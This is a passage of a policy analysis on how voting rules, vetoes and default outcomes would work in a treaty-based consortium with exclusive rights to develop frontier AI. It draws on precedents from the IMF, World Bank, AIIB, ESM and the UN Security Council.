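The Dutch result is a reason to be careful with these indices too. The United States could block an 85 percent decision alone and the Dutch-led group could not, regardless of their index scores. The preference-based studies do give a better idea of which members others would seek as partners. Drafters who already know, for example, that some members depend on one funder's chips should test a voting rule with those members as a bloc as well as separately. They should also check who has a veto, which takes only subtraction and requires no assumptions about behaviour.

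The choice of index can matter as much as the treatment of blocs. The main alternative to Banzhaf's is the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures how often a member's votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one when members join one by one in random order. In Petróczy's example, one member has 20 percent of the votes and 100 equal small members share the rest. Under a simple majority, the large member has 74 percent of the power on the Banzhaf index and 25 percent on the Shapley–Shubik index. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) applies another index to the IMF, under which 111 of 188 countries have no power.

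Coleman thought the Shapley–Shubik index was wrong for most public decisions because it models a vote as a contest over a prize that the winners divide. A law or a public good has the same consequences for a member whether or not that member was on the winning side. Ending exclusivity is mostly a decision of this kind, so Coleman's measures and Banzhaf's suit it better. The case for them is less clear if funders offer cheap computing time in return for votes, since members would then be bargaining over a prize.

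### Total votes or votes cast

A treaty also has to say what the required majority is a percentage of. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against if the required majority is a share of all votes, as with the IMF's 70 and 85 percent majorities, but makes the proposal easier to pass if the majority is a share of the votes cast.

Suppose B abstains on a proposal to end exclusivity, and the requirement is 67 percent. If the rule counts all votes, A still needs 67, so it needs both C and D. If the rule counts only the 80 votes cast, A needs 53.6, so C's support is enough because A and C have 55 together. In general, if members with *a* percent of the votes abstain and the rule requires *R* percent of the votes cast, a proposal needs only *R* × (100 − *a*) ÷ 100 percent of all votes.

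Counting only votes cast can also create new vetoes. The voting weight needed to block a proposal falls as turnout falls, so a member too small to block a proposal at a full meeting may be able to block it when turnout is low. A dominant funder could also pass a proposal by itself. If only A and C voted, A's 40 votes would be 73 percent of those cast, enough to end exclusivity over C's objection.

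A quorum, or minimum attendance, would prevent that, but it could give A another way to block. If members with two-thirds of the votes had to be present, A could stop any meeting by staying away, because the other four have only 60 percent. For a decision as serious as opening, it is probably safer to require a share of all votes, including those not cast. But this lets a large funder block without voting against, which suits a government that doesn't want to explain its position.

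### China in the AIIB and large states in the European Stability Mechanism

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development bank based in Beijing, settles ordinary matters in its Board of Governors by a majority of the votes cast, according to China Daily's bilingual text of its founding articles. The most important decisions need a "Super Majority" of at least two-thirds of the governors, who must hold at least three-fourths of all votes, including those not cast. A member with more than 25 percent of the votes can therefore block these decisions alone, as the AIIB explains in a filing for investors.

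China is the only member in that position. When the founders signed the articles, it was due to provide 30.34 percent of the capital, according to Global Trade Review's *AIIB launches with China behind the wheel*. The Center for Global Development put China's share of the votes at 26.06 percent, just over the 25 percent it needs for a veto. Its vote share is lower than its capital share because of basic votes and the 600 extra votes each founding member gets. Lichtenstein, the bank's first general counsel, writes that votes based on shares make up less than 90 percent of the total. China would not have had a veto if the rules had been slightly more generous to small members.

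China's position still looks secure. The Congressional Research Service (2023) put its share of the votes at 27 percent, which is higher than at the signing. Under the articles, as printed by the UK Government, increasing the bank's capital requires a Super Majority. China could therefore block any attempt by the other members to dilute its votes by creating new shares and buying them, a power the United States lacks at the World Bank.

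The veto doesn't let China pass anything by itself. It would still need about 48 more points of voting power and the support of governors from many small states. The bank had 111 approved members in January 2026 (AIIB, 2026), so if each had a governor, 74 would have to agree, and 38 small members could block a decision together.

The European Stability Mechanism (ESM), which lends to euro-area governments in financial trouble, also gives its members one vote per share. But under its treaty, every majority is a share of the votes cast (European Stability Mechanism, 2026). Members need 80 percent to appoint the managing director or approve the accounts, so a state with more than 20 percent can block these decisions if everyone votes. The quorum is two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the votes. At the lowest turnout this allows, a state with a little over 13.3 percent of all votes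 could block them.

Lending to a member, or changing the fund's capital, normally takes unanimity among those who vote, so Malta can stop either as easily as Germany can. In an emergency, when the European Commission and the European Central Bank both conclude that delay would threaten the euro area's economic and financial sustainability, a loan needs only 85 percent of the votes cast. A state can then block the loan alone only if it holds more than 15 percent of the votes cast.

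An AI consortium might want a similar emergency rule for restoring exclusivity after an accident, and it would face the same question of which members should keep a veto. It might also have to decide what happens when a member stops paying. The ESM suspends a defaulting member's votes and recalculates the majorities without them. In the five-member consortium, suspending B would raise A's share of the votes from 40 to 50 percent, so B's default would strengthen A's veto.

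The two institutions also differ in what a state has to do to block a decision. At the ESM, abstaining doesn't prevent a unanimous decision, and a state with less than a third of the votes can't prevent a quorum by staying away. A government that wants to block a loan therefore has to vote against it. At the AIIB, China can block a capital increase simply by not voting.

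## Deciding what happens when the vote fails

A veto can only stop proposals, so its value depends on what happens when a proposal fails. On the UN Security Council, any of the five permanent members can veto a decision on anything except procedure. The Council's sanctions on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War had no end date. Lifting them took a new resolution, so the United States could keep them in place with its veto. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, calls this power the "reverse veto", a term from the lawyer David Caron.

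The Council's sanctions on Mali, by contrast, ran out unless the Council renewed them. In August 2023, 13 of the 15 members voted to renew them and only Russia voted against, according to SCProcedure's *Multiple draft resolutions put to a vote on the same immediate issue* (2025). Russia's veto ended these sanctions, while the American veto preserved the others, because the defaults were different.

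For a consortium, the default is what happens to exclusivity if no proposal gets the required majority.

### Three clauses for the same five members

Suppose again that A has 40 percent of the votes, B 20, C and D 15 each, and E 10, and that a proposal needs two-thirds. The treaty could contain any of these clauses:

| Clause | What members vote on | If the vote fails | What A can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
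| Continuation: exclusivity lasts until a vote ends it | Ending exclusivity | Exclusivity continues | Prolong exclusivity |
| Expiry: exclusivity ends on a date unless a vote renews it | Renewing exclusivity | Exclusivity ends | Force opening on that date |
| Event: exclusivity ends when something happens, unless a vote stops the opening | Stopping the opening | Exclusivity ends | Force opening once the event has happened |

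The other four members have 60 percent of the votes between them, so they can't pass anything without A. A's power to prevent action, in Coleman's sense, is therefore 100 percent in all three cases. A can stop the others from ending exclusivity under continuation, and from prolonging it under the expiry and event clauses.

A can't get the opposite result alone under any of the clauses, because its 40 percent is short of two-thirds. Smaller members can also combine to block a vote. B and C together have 35 percent, as do B and D, and C, D and E have 40. Under expiry, any of these groups could force opening even if A wanted to renew.

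Nine of the 32 possible coalitions reach two-thirds. If every member were equally likely to vote either way, exclusivity would survive 23 times in 32 under continuation but only nine times in 32 under expiry. Real members wouldn't vote at random, but this large difference comes only from changing the question, with the votes and the required majority kept the same.

A treaty could also combine a fixed date with the option of an earlier vote to open. If both decisions took two-thirds, A could prevent opening before the date and force it on the date. (The "Intelsat for AGI" draft has a date too, 2045.)

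An event clause needs more drafting. The event might be a finding by independent experts that certain safeguards work. Galbraith says a clause letting someone outside the Council end a resolution has three components: who can activate it, what standard they must apply, and how long the resolution then takes to end. If the consortium's members had to certify the event by a two-thirds vote, A could block it, and the event clause would work like continuation.

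The Security Council has used event clauses with mixed results. According to a letter published by the United Nations (2016), the Council ended earlier sanctions on Iran on 16 January 2016, the day it received a report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirming that Iran had taken the agreed steps. That worked because an outside body checked a specific list of actions. But in 1999 the Council tied the end of certain sanctions on the Taliban to their handing over Osama bin Laden, which, as Galbraith points out, his death made impossible. An AI treaty could have the same problem if it named a test that later became obsolete, so it would need some other way to end exclusivity.

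### Reversed votes at the WTO and in the European Union

Under the trade rules that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), a dispute ruling took effect only by consensus, so the losing government could block it. Since 1995, WTO members have adopted a ruling automatically unless they reject it by consensus or a party appeals. The winner would have to join that consensus, so rejection is practically impossible.

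The reversal applies to adopting rulings but not to appointing the judges who hear appeals, which still requires consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and from December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members to hear a case. A government that lost could then keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing. Similarly, if an event clause required two-thirds of the votes to appoint the experts who certify the event, A could block appointments to prolong exclusivity.

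The EU has made it harder for governments to block fines on euro-area countries that break its budget rules. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), the process starts when the Council, where the governments vote, decides that a country has failed to correct an excessive deficit. The European Commission then has 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2 percent of the country's GDP. The fine stands unless a qualified majority in the Council rejects it within ten days. The Council can also change the recommendation by a qualified majority. Governments that sympathise with the offender therefore need a large majority to stop the fine, whereas in an ordinary vote a blocking minority would be enough.

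The European Commission still has to make the recommendation. A 2020 review, summarised in the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), found that the reversed vote had increased the Commission's role but that the Commission had refrained from proposing financial sanctions. The 2025 proposal would drop two related penalties, both compulsory deposits, and revise the fine to match a newer policy of smaller, more gradual sanctions.

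A reversed vote thus gives a lot of power to whoever starts the process, including the power not to start it. If the consortium's director alone could declare that the event had happened, and depended on A for most of the budget, A might not need its votes to prolong exclusivity.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The governments most worried about cheating couldn't be sure that the Security Council would vote for new sanctions if Iran broke the deal, because Russia or China might veto them. The negotiators therefore wrote Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect, so that the Council would vote on whether to continue the relief instead of whether to impose sanctions.

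Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so France, the United Kingdom and the United States could each, in principle, start the process and guarantee that the sanctions returned. Galbraith notes that this arrangement was close to the opposite of Caron's 1993 proposal, which would have let a supermajority of the Council end a measure over a permanent member's objection.

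France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Security Council voted on a draft resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran. The draft needed nine votes in favour but received four, with nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. On 26 September Russia and China tried to extend Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026, and lost by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

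No member cast a veto in either vote. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against both drafts, but a permanent member's vote against is a veto only if the draft has the nine votes it otherwise needs. SCProcedure lists both drafts as having "insufficient votes" and lists others as "vetoed". The default applied without a veto, and the three governments would have needed one only if at least five more members had supported the relief.

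Russia and Iran never accepted the result. Russia said before the first vote that there were no legal or procedural grounds for restoring the sanctions, and the United Kingdom replied that the resolution required only a notification. Part of the dispute was over whether the process had to start with a referral under the deal's own dispute procedure, as claimed in a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated. Galbraith had pointed out ten years earlier that the deal called for this step, which would normally take up to 35 days.

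States had also disagreed over who could give notice. In 2020 the United States, which had left the deal two years before, claimed in a letter published by the United Nations (2020) that the resolution still gave it a "fixed right" to bring the sanctions back. It declared the sanctions restored that September, but most of the Council rejected the claim. An AI treaty with a similar trigger should specify whether a member that has withdrawn or stopped paying can still use it.

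Russia and China hold that the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 reached its expiry date. Because of this disagreement, the committee that oversees the sanctions still had no chair in September 2026 and couldn't work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). On 17 September 2026 the Council voted on whether to keep a panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China voted against, and this time their votes were vetoes. The panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports, so blocking the renewal was enough to end it. The United Kingdom maintains that the sanctions themselves still bind every state.

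A consortium could be in the same position if its ban on outside development continued by default but its inspectors' mandate needed renewing. A funder that couldn't end the ban could then block the renewal and stop the inspections that made the ban enforceable. Giving the ban and the inspectors' mandate the same default would be safer.

A dispute over whether exclusivity had ended could do even more damage, because exclusivity depends on each member's own laws. If A claimed that the event had happened and the others denied it, A could lift its ban while they kept theirs. A's companies could then legally train frontier models while the other members' companies could not. The treaty would need a court or other body to settle the question before any member lifted its ban.

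### Whether a delay is easier to undo than an opening

The main argument for continuation is that opening is hard to reverse, since outsiders would keep the consortium's techniques even if the members restored the ban. Companies would also have built data centres and hired staff, and their governments would have a reason to protect them. If the members instead delay opening by a year, they can reconsider the next year with better evidence, so continuing the monopoly seems sensible when they are unsure.

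But a delay can have lasting effects too. The consortium would keep gaining experience, data and customers while the law prevented anyone else from catching up. If training costs keep rising as Abecassis and colleagues project, an outsider that could have afforded to compete at the start might not be able to by the end. After ten or fifteen years, a right to develop frontier AI might be worth very little to a country without the engineers or the chips. The countries that lost most from the delay might also have no vote, because they had never joined.

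The harm from techniques that spread too early still seems harder to repair. The members could reduce the consortium's lead later by licensing its models cheaply or selling some of its data centres, though the consortium's owners might resist both. They would have no similar remedy once thousands of people knew a dangerous method. This is a good reason to start with continuation as the default, at least while the members can't tell how dangerous ending the monopoly would be.

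The argument is a weaker reason to let A decide how long continuation lasts. It depends on the members being able to correct a delay when they review it, but under a two-thirds rule A can force another delay at every review. Even if the other four all concluded that the danger had passed, they could not end the monopoly without A.

### The price of renewal

An expiry date prevents that, and it may also make the treaty easier to agree on. Galbraith argues that hesitant governments are more willing to accept a measure if it is easier to leave. A country that feared a permanent monopoly might join one that had to be renewed. Intelsat's founders also began with an interim period.

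However, expiry lets A demand concessions in return for its vote to renew. It could ask for more computing time, a smaller bill or control over senior appointments, and the others would probably agree if they feared opening more than A did. A could ask again at the next renewal. As Galbraith says of Security Council resolutions, whoever can end a measure has more power to demand changes to it.

The Council's permission for UN aid convoys to enter Syria without the government's consent is an example of this. The permission lapsed unless the Council renewed it. In December 2019 Russia and China vetoed a renewal. The following month the Council adopted a version that cut the border crossings from four to two and the term from a year to six months. In July 2020, after two more vetoes, the Council kept only one crossing. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a one-year renewal and got a six-month one instead.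 Each of these vetoed drafts had 13 votes, according to SCProcedure's list. In July 2023 Russia vetoed another draft with 13 votes, its own draft got only two, and the permission lapsed.

The members who want renewal are in a weak position because any draft that passes is better for them than none. They could threaten to refuse concessions and accept opening, but the threat would work only if A believed they meant it.

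A deadline can also arrive before the safeguards are ready. Galbraith describes expiry dates as far more rigid than clauses that let someone end a measure when there is a reason to. In the Iranian case, the Europeans had offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, dealt with concerns about its uranium and returned to negotiations. They said Iran had not done enough, and diplomats ran out of time. Safety research could easily miss its deadline too, and the consortium might be tempted to rush a dangerous training run before its monopoly expired.

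Short renewals limit how long a bad decision lasts. If the members renew for a year, they can respond to new evidence soon, and they don't have to extend the monopoly for another decade when the safeguards need only ten more months. But short renewals also give A more chances to bargain. Over ten years, one-year terms would require nine renewals, while five-year terms would require one. Outside developers would also find it hard to plan, since their investments might become legal next year or not for another decade.

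A compromise would use long terms but allow one short extension by a smaller majority. If independent experts reported that the safeguards weren't ready, 51 percent of the votes could extend exclusivity by six months. B, C, D and E could then pass the extension with their 60 percent even if A objected. The treaty would have to limit the number of extensions, or the same four members could keep renewing exclusivity six months at a time.

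### A renewal majority that rises over time

The treaty could also make each renewal harder to pass than the one before. This would let a modest majority keep exclusivity while the danger is poorly understood, but require wider agreement the longer it lasts. To illustrate with invented figures, the first renewal might require 51 percent of all votes, the second 67 percent and the third 85 percent.

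| Renewal | Required majority | Who can force opening alone | Other groups that can force it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51 percent | Nobody | A with any other member; B, C and D together |
| Second | 67 percent | A | B with C or D; C, D and E together |
| Third | 85 percent | A or B | Any two of C, D and E |

Even at the first renewal, A needs only one ally to force opening. E is enough, because the other three members have only 50 percent of the vote.

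The schedule protects the consortium from a sudden exit by its largest funder in the early years. Later it gives that funder, and then the next largest, the power to demand concessions in return for renewal. By the third renewal A and B would each have to agree, and each could hold out for a better offer than the other. The schedule works best if the members want exclusivity to become easier to end over time. If the danger might grow as models become more capable, they may want it to become harder to end.

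The members would also have to limit the length of each renewal. Otherwise B, C, D and E, knowing that A would soon be able to block them, could use their 60 percent at the first renewal to extend exclusivity for thirty years. The members would have to make the schedule hard to amend too, or an amendment could keep the requirement at 51 percent.

The names in the table are correct only if vote shares stay the same. If A added no chips and its share fell to 29.5 percent, as in the earlier example, it could no longer force opening by itself at the second renewal, but it could at the third.

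The members could reach a similar end by keeping continuation as the default and lowering the majority needed to end exclusivity from 85 percent to 67 and then 51. At first A or B could prolong exclusivity alone, then only A could, and finally no member could. No member could ever force opening alone, because even at 51 percent A would need B, C or D. This schedule seems better if the members worry both about a funder that wants to leave early and about one that never wants to open. The drawback is that in the early years A or B could keep the monopoly going even if every other member wanted to end it.

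## How the United States has used and kept its veto at the IMF and World Bank

The IMF's rules and quotas stay as they are until enough members accept new ones. The United States has always had a large enough share of the votes to block the biggest changes, and it has delayed several of them for years, though seldom by voting no. In most of the long delays, American officials had supported the reform at the IMF and then had to wait for Congress to approve it.

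| Proposal | Agreed or raised | Took effect | Support without the United States | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment: a one-off allocation of SDRs | September 1997 | August 2009 | About 78 percent of votes | Almost 12 years |
| Reform of quotas and the Executive Board | December 2010 | January 2016 | 77.3 percent of votes | Just over 5 years |
| General allocation of SDRs | Spring 2020 | August 2021 | No formal count | About 16 months |
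| Increase of all quotas by half | December 2023 | Not by mid-October 2026 | 72.78 percent of quotas, in October 2025 | Almost 3 years so far |

### Where Congress comes in

An amendment to the IMF's Articles goes through two stages. First the Board of Governors approves the text, with the US Treasury Secretary casting the American vote. Then each government decides whether to accept it, and the amendment comes into force for everyone once three-fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the votes, have accepted it. Quota increases also have a second stage, because the IMF can't change a member's quota without that member's consent.

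American law gives Congress control of that second stage. The Treasury may not accept an amendment or consent to a change in the American quota unless Congress authorises it. Congress may also have to appropriate money, depending on how budget officials treat the transaction, according to the Congressional Research Service's April 2015 briefing *IMF Reforms*.

Congress tends to handle requests to approve IMF reforms within large spending bills. Opponents can therefore block a reform by keeping it out of the bill, without anyone having to vote against the reform itself. The Treasury can ask again the next year, but the IMF's other members cannot force Congress to decide.

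### Twelve years for the Fourth Amendment

By the late 1990s more than a fifth of the IMF's members had never received any SDRs, because they had joined after the last allocation, in 1981. The Fourth Amendment was meant to correct this with a special allocation of about SDR 21 billion. The governors approved it in September 1997, with American support.

By the summer of 2009, 133 other members had accepted it, more than the required three-fifths, but they had only about 78 percent of the votes. Congress had still not authorised the Treasury to accept.

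The financial crisis prompted the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, to call in April 2009 for urgent ratification of the amendment. Congress authorised US acceptance in June, in a spending law mainly for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The United States accepted the amendment on 5 August, and it came into force on 10 August.

The speed of that last step suggests that only American consent was missing by then. Many other governments had also taken years to accept, and before the crisis few of them treated the matter as urgent, so the United States was not responsible for the full twelve years. Its veto mattered most at the end, when the others had done their part and the date depended on Congress alone.

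### Five years for the 2010 reforms

The reforms of December 2010 doubled quotas and moved about 6 percent of quota shares to emerging economies, which would make China the third-largest shareholder. They also ended the right of the five largest members to appoint directors to the Executive Board, so every director would be elected.

The United States had little to lose from the reforms. According to the Congressional Research Service, total U.S. financial commitments would not rise, because the country would move money from the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a standing set of loans members have promised the IMF. Its voting weight would fall slightly but stay above 15 percent. American officials had pushed for some of the reforms.

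The Obama administration asked Congress for approval in its budgets for 2014, 2015 and 2016. Opponents argued that the IMF didn't need larger quotas because it had found other ways to raise money in a crisis. They also doubted that emerging economies supported the IMF's existing norms. By April 2015 the reforms lacked only American approval. Congress gave it that December, and the reforms took effect in January 2016, more than three years after the governors' target of October 2012.

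The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) shows that 149 members with 94.04 percent of the votes had accepted the amendment to reform the Executive Board by 21 January 2016. The United States had 16.74 percent, so the other 148 had 77.30 percent. The 40 members that had not accepted had less than 6 percent, so the amendment would have failed without the United States even if all 40 had accepted it.

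The quota increase itself needed the consent of members with only 70 percent of quotas. The United States had about 17 percent, so the other members could have met that condition without it. But the governors had also made the increase depend on the amendment coming into force, so the American veto over the amendment was also a veto over the increase.

That link also protected the United States from the inaction of its own Congress. Without it, the increase could have gone ahead on the 70 percent condition alone. If every other member had then doubled its quota while the American quota stayed the same, the American share of quotas would have fallen to about 9 percent, and the United States would have lost its veto until Congress acted. Because of the link, no member's quota could increase until Congress acted.

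Congress also got a concession in return for its consent. In 2010 the IMF had created an exemption for Greece that allowed unusually large loans to a country that might be unable to repay its debts, provided its crisis threatened to spread. The 2015 law pressed for the exemption's repeal, and the Executive Board repealed it in January 2016, the month the quota reforms took effect.

### The allocation of 2021

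A general allocation of SDRs needs 85 percent of the votes but no amendment, and each member's share is proportional to its quota. When the pandemic began, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, suggested a large one. In April 2020 the Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, opposed it, saying about 70 percent of the money would go to G20 countries, most of which didn't need it.

The governors never voted on an allocation that year, so nobody knows how many votes it would have had without the United States. Under the Articles, the managing director has to establish that an allocation has broad support before proposing it, and no proposal could pass against American opposition. India also opposed an allocation, but its share of the votes was far too small to block one.

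The American executive had caused this delay and was able to end it when a new administration changed the country's position. Janet Yellen, Mnuchin's successor, backed an allocation in February 2021. The governors approved it on 2 August, and on 23 August members received SDR 456 billion, worth about $650 billion.

Congress still influenced the size of the allocation. Under American law, the Treasury needs authorisation from Congress if an allocation would give the United States more SDRs in one five-year period than its quota. Since allocations are proportional to quotas, the American allocation stays within that limit only if the total is no larger than all members' quotas combined, which came to about SDR 476 billion in 2021. The allocation that year was SDR 456 billion, so the Treasury could approve it after consulting Congress, without a new law. The amount was probably chosen to fit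 the limit, so an American statute in effect capped what the whole membership received.

For comparison, the United States supported a general allocation in 2009, and the IMF made it in August, less than five months after the G20 leaders endorsed it in April.

### The quota increase agreed in 2023

In December 2023 the IMF's Board of Governors approved a 50 percent increase in every member's quota. It passed with 92.9 percent of the votes (Kipruto, 2023, *IMF greenlights 50% quota boost for global financial stability*). Members other than the United States have only about 83.5 percent, so the United States must have voted in favour.

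This time the increase itself needs the consent of members with 85 percent of quotas. By 30 April 2025, members with 70.22 percent had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025). The United States has about 17.4 percent of quotas, so from that date at the latest, its consent would have been enough to reach 85 percent.

Progress after that was slow. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) reports that 132 members, with 72.78 percent of total quotas, had consented by the end of October 2025. The United States, Italy and Mexico were among the 59 that had not. Afghanistan, Myanmar and Venezuela were unable to consent. Even if every member except the United States had consented, the total would still have been under 83 percent.

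The second condition is that participants with 90 percent of the commitments to the NAB agree to reduce them. By October 2025, 38 of the 40 participants had agreed, and they held 83.90 percent of the commitments. The United States holds nearly all of the rest, so it can also block this condition alone.

Petróczy wrongly treats the quota increase as effective from the end of 2024. The first deadline for consents was 15 November 2024, but the IMF extended it by six months because too few members had consented. It then extended the deadline three more times, the last time to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). The error does not affect Petróczy's power indices. All quotas would rise in the same proportion, so voting shares would not change, as the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* explains.

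The American government says it wants the increase. The administration requested it in the budget for fiscal 2026, but Congress left it out of the spending bill passed in March 2026, as the journalist David Lawder reported. That spring the US Treasury said it remained committed to securing approval, and in October it was still working to do so, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026). At a meeting in Bangkok on 16 and 17 October, the IMF's ministerial committee again urged members to finish their domestic procedures. China's central bank did the same there, according to TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*.

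Congress isn't under much pressure, because the delay has little effect on the IMF for now. When the governors approved the increase, the IMF said it was meant to replace borrowed money with permanent money while keeping lending capacity the same. Most of the lenders have extended their loans until the increase takes effect, some of them to the end of 2027 at the latest. In October 2025 the IMF described itself as adequately resourced, although its lending capacity was down about 2 percent because six lenders had yet to ratify their extensions.

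The United States can't easily defeat the increase by letting time run out, because the Executive Board can extend the deadline by a simple majority of the votes cast. The other members could keep extending it for years while the United States prevents the increase from taking effect.

### How the veto survived a falling share

At its founding, the IMF required 80 percent of the votes to pass an amendment, so a member needed more than 20 percent to block one. The United States had about a third. Its share fell as the IMF admitted new members and other economies grew. By the late 1970s it was about to drop just below 20 percent, partly because oil exporters were getting larger quotas.

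The Second Amendment to the IMF's Articles of Agreement, in force from April 1978, raised the majority required for amendments to 85 percent, which lowered the share of votes needed to block one from just over 20 percent to just over 15. The World Bank made the same change in 1989, when the American share there was slipping below 20 percent and Japan's was growing. The usual explanation for both changes is that the United States accepted a smaller share on condition that it kept its veto.

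The timing fits that explanation well, though other members also had reasons to agree. A required majority of 85 percent also gave a joint veto to any group of countries with between 15 and 20 percent of the votes. The Congressional Research Service points out that European members of the IMF can still block major decisions together.

The 85 percent rule seems to have begun as a European demand. It first appeared in the First Amendment of 1969, which created SDRs and required 85 percent of the votes to allocate them. The United States had more than 20 percent of the votes, so it could have blocked an allocation even under an 80 percent rule. The six members of the European Economic Community (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands) together had between 15 and 20 percent, so they could block one only if the required majority was above 80 percent. Histories of the negotiations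 generally describe the rule as a concession to the six, who wanted a say over new reserves comparable to that of the United States. Nine years later, the United States kept its veto over amendments through the same 85 percent threshold.

A consortium could face the same bargain. In the five-member example, A loses its veto when its ageing chips bring its share down to 29.5 percent. If A foresaw this, it could refuse, while it still had 40 percent, to approve any new division of contributions unless the required majority rose to 71 percent, which would let it block with 29.5. The others might well agree if they needed A's chips or money more than they minded its veto. The required majority, which the founders had chosen for safety, could then rise for unrelated reasons.

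The United States can't rely on another increase in the required majority. Its voting share is already only slightly above 15 percent at both institutions. A further increase, to 90 percent for example, would require an amendment, and other members would have to vote for it knowing that it would help the United States and possibly China, whose share is growing.

### Why voting weights change slowly

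Members' shares at the IMF change mostly when some quotas rise faster than others, because a country that is losing economic weight can refuse a cut to its quota. Members that would lose from a new distribution also vote on whether to approve it, which requires 85 percent of the vote.

The World Bank gives its members a different protection, called a pre-emptive right. When the Bank issues new shares, each member can buy the same proportion of them as it holds of the existing shares. A member that does so keeps its share of the capital. Vestergaard and Wade (2025), in *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank*, argue that this right lets any shareholder veto the dilution of its relative voting share.

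"Veto" is a slightly strong word for this, because the member has to pay. The United States would keep its share in a World Bank capital increase only if Congress authorised the purchase. If Congress doesn't act, the United States could therefore lose its veto at the World Bank, whereas at the IMF inaction can hold up everyone's increase and protect the American share.

The World Bank uses selective capital increases to change members' relative shares, allowing some members to buy more than their existing proportion. It had carried out six by 2008. A general capital increase leaves the proportions unchanged.

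Reforms in 2008 and 2010 moved 4.59 percentage points of voting power to developing and transition countries, raising their share to 47.19 percent. Vestergaard and Wade interviewed more than a dozen directors, staff members and former directors. Many said that the new distribution came from ad hoc "backroom deals", despite an official framework based largely on economic weight. The results were uneven. Argentina, for example, still has more shares than Indonesia, although its economy is little more than a third as large.

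The obstacles Vestergaard and Wade describe are mostly rivalries between particular countries. The United States has resisted any large increase in China's votes, Japan doesn't want China to overtake it, and the larger European states don't want to lose their separate seats on the board. The members adopted a formula in 2016 and used it for a selective capital increase in 2018, but it didn't remove these conflicts, and Vestergaard and Wade find that the reforms have changed voting shares only slightly. The members also promised in 2010 to review shareholdings every five years, but they may decide after a review that no change is necessary.

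While the 2025 review was under way, Vestergaard and Wade thought it might end in stalemate, symbolic changes or, at best, a new system that limited how far a member's votes could depart from its economic weight. The World Bank's list of votes for April 2026 shows no sign of such limits. Japan still had more votes than China, although China's economy is about four times as large.

Voting weights can also change without any decision to change them. The World Bank's founders gave each member 250 basic votes, and these once made up more than 10 percent of the total. As the Bank issued more shares without adding basic votes, basic votes fell to 2.8 percent of the total. Small members lost influence because the treaty protected them with a fixed number of votes rather than a fixed percentage. The 2008 reform partly corrected this.

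The IMF's next round of negotiations has barely begun. In April 2026 the chair of its ministerial committee endorsed principles under which reforms should be "pragmatic, gradual, transparent, inclusive, widely acceptable" (IMF, 2026). China wants a new quota formula and a timetable for changing shares. The US Treasury also says any realignment should follow a new formula, according to IANS. But the two governments may have very different formulas in mind, and changing the shares requires 85 percent of the votes.

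### Consensus and delays with other causes

The American veto explains only part of US influence at the World Bank, which rarely takes votes at any level. On its executive board, the chair listens to the discussion and states whether there is a consensus. Directors' personal skill also matters. Vestergaard and Wade report that Japan's directors have often had less influence than their share of the votes, the second largest, would suggest.

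But board members and staff also said that voting shares clearly shape the negotiations, because everyone in the room knows them. Informal agreement doesn't remove a veto if people drop proposals they expect to lose. There was no vote to count in the SDR allocation of 2020, for example, but the American position still determined when it could happen.

The objection is even weaker for the second stage of an IMF reform. Even if members reach a consensus on a text, the IMF then counts acceptances to two decimal places, and the reform takes effect only when the total is high enough. The reforms of 2010 and 2023 both had wide agreement at the first stage but stalled at the second.

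Some delays had other causes. In 2008 the governors approved an amendment that tripled basic votes. Congress authorised American acceptance in June 2009, in the same law that covered the Fourth Amendment, but the 2008 amendment came into force only in March 2011, after enough other members had accepted it. Even with the United States in favour, an 85 percent majority needs members with about 82 percent of the remaining votes, and governments that have no objection can take a long time to put an amendment through their parliaments.

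The United States also has influence that doesn't depend on the 85 percent rule. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* (2026) reports that the IMF scaled back its work on climate and gender under pressure from the Trump administration. The IMF also appointed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's former chief of staff to its second-highest post. A threat to leave or withhold money could have similar effects under any voting rule. In a consortium, a member that supplied most of the chips would have this kind of influence even without a veto.

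The four delays in the table are also not a random sample of IMF decisions. They are well known because they were long. They show that a large member can hold up a widely supported change for years, but they are weak evidence of how often one would.

### A legislature behind the vote to open

If a consortium copied the IMF's two stages, its largest member could vote to end exclusivity and still prevent it from ending. That member's government might sincerely support the opening, but its legislature might never take it up. The other members would have nobody to bargain with, since the largest member's negotiators would already agree with them.

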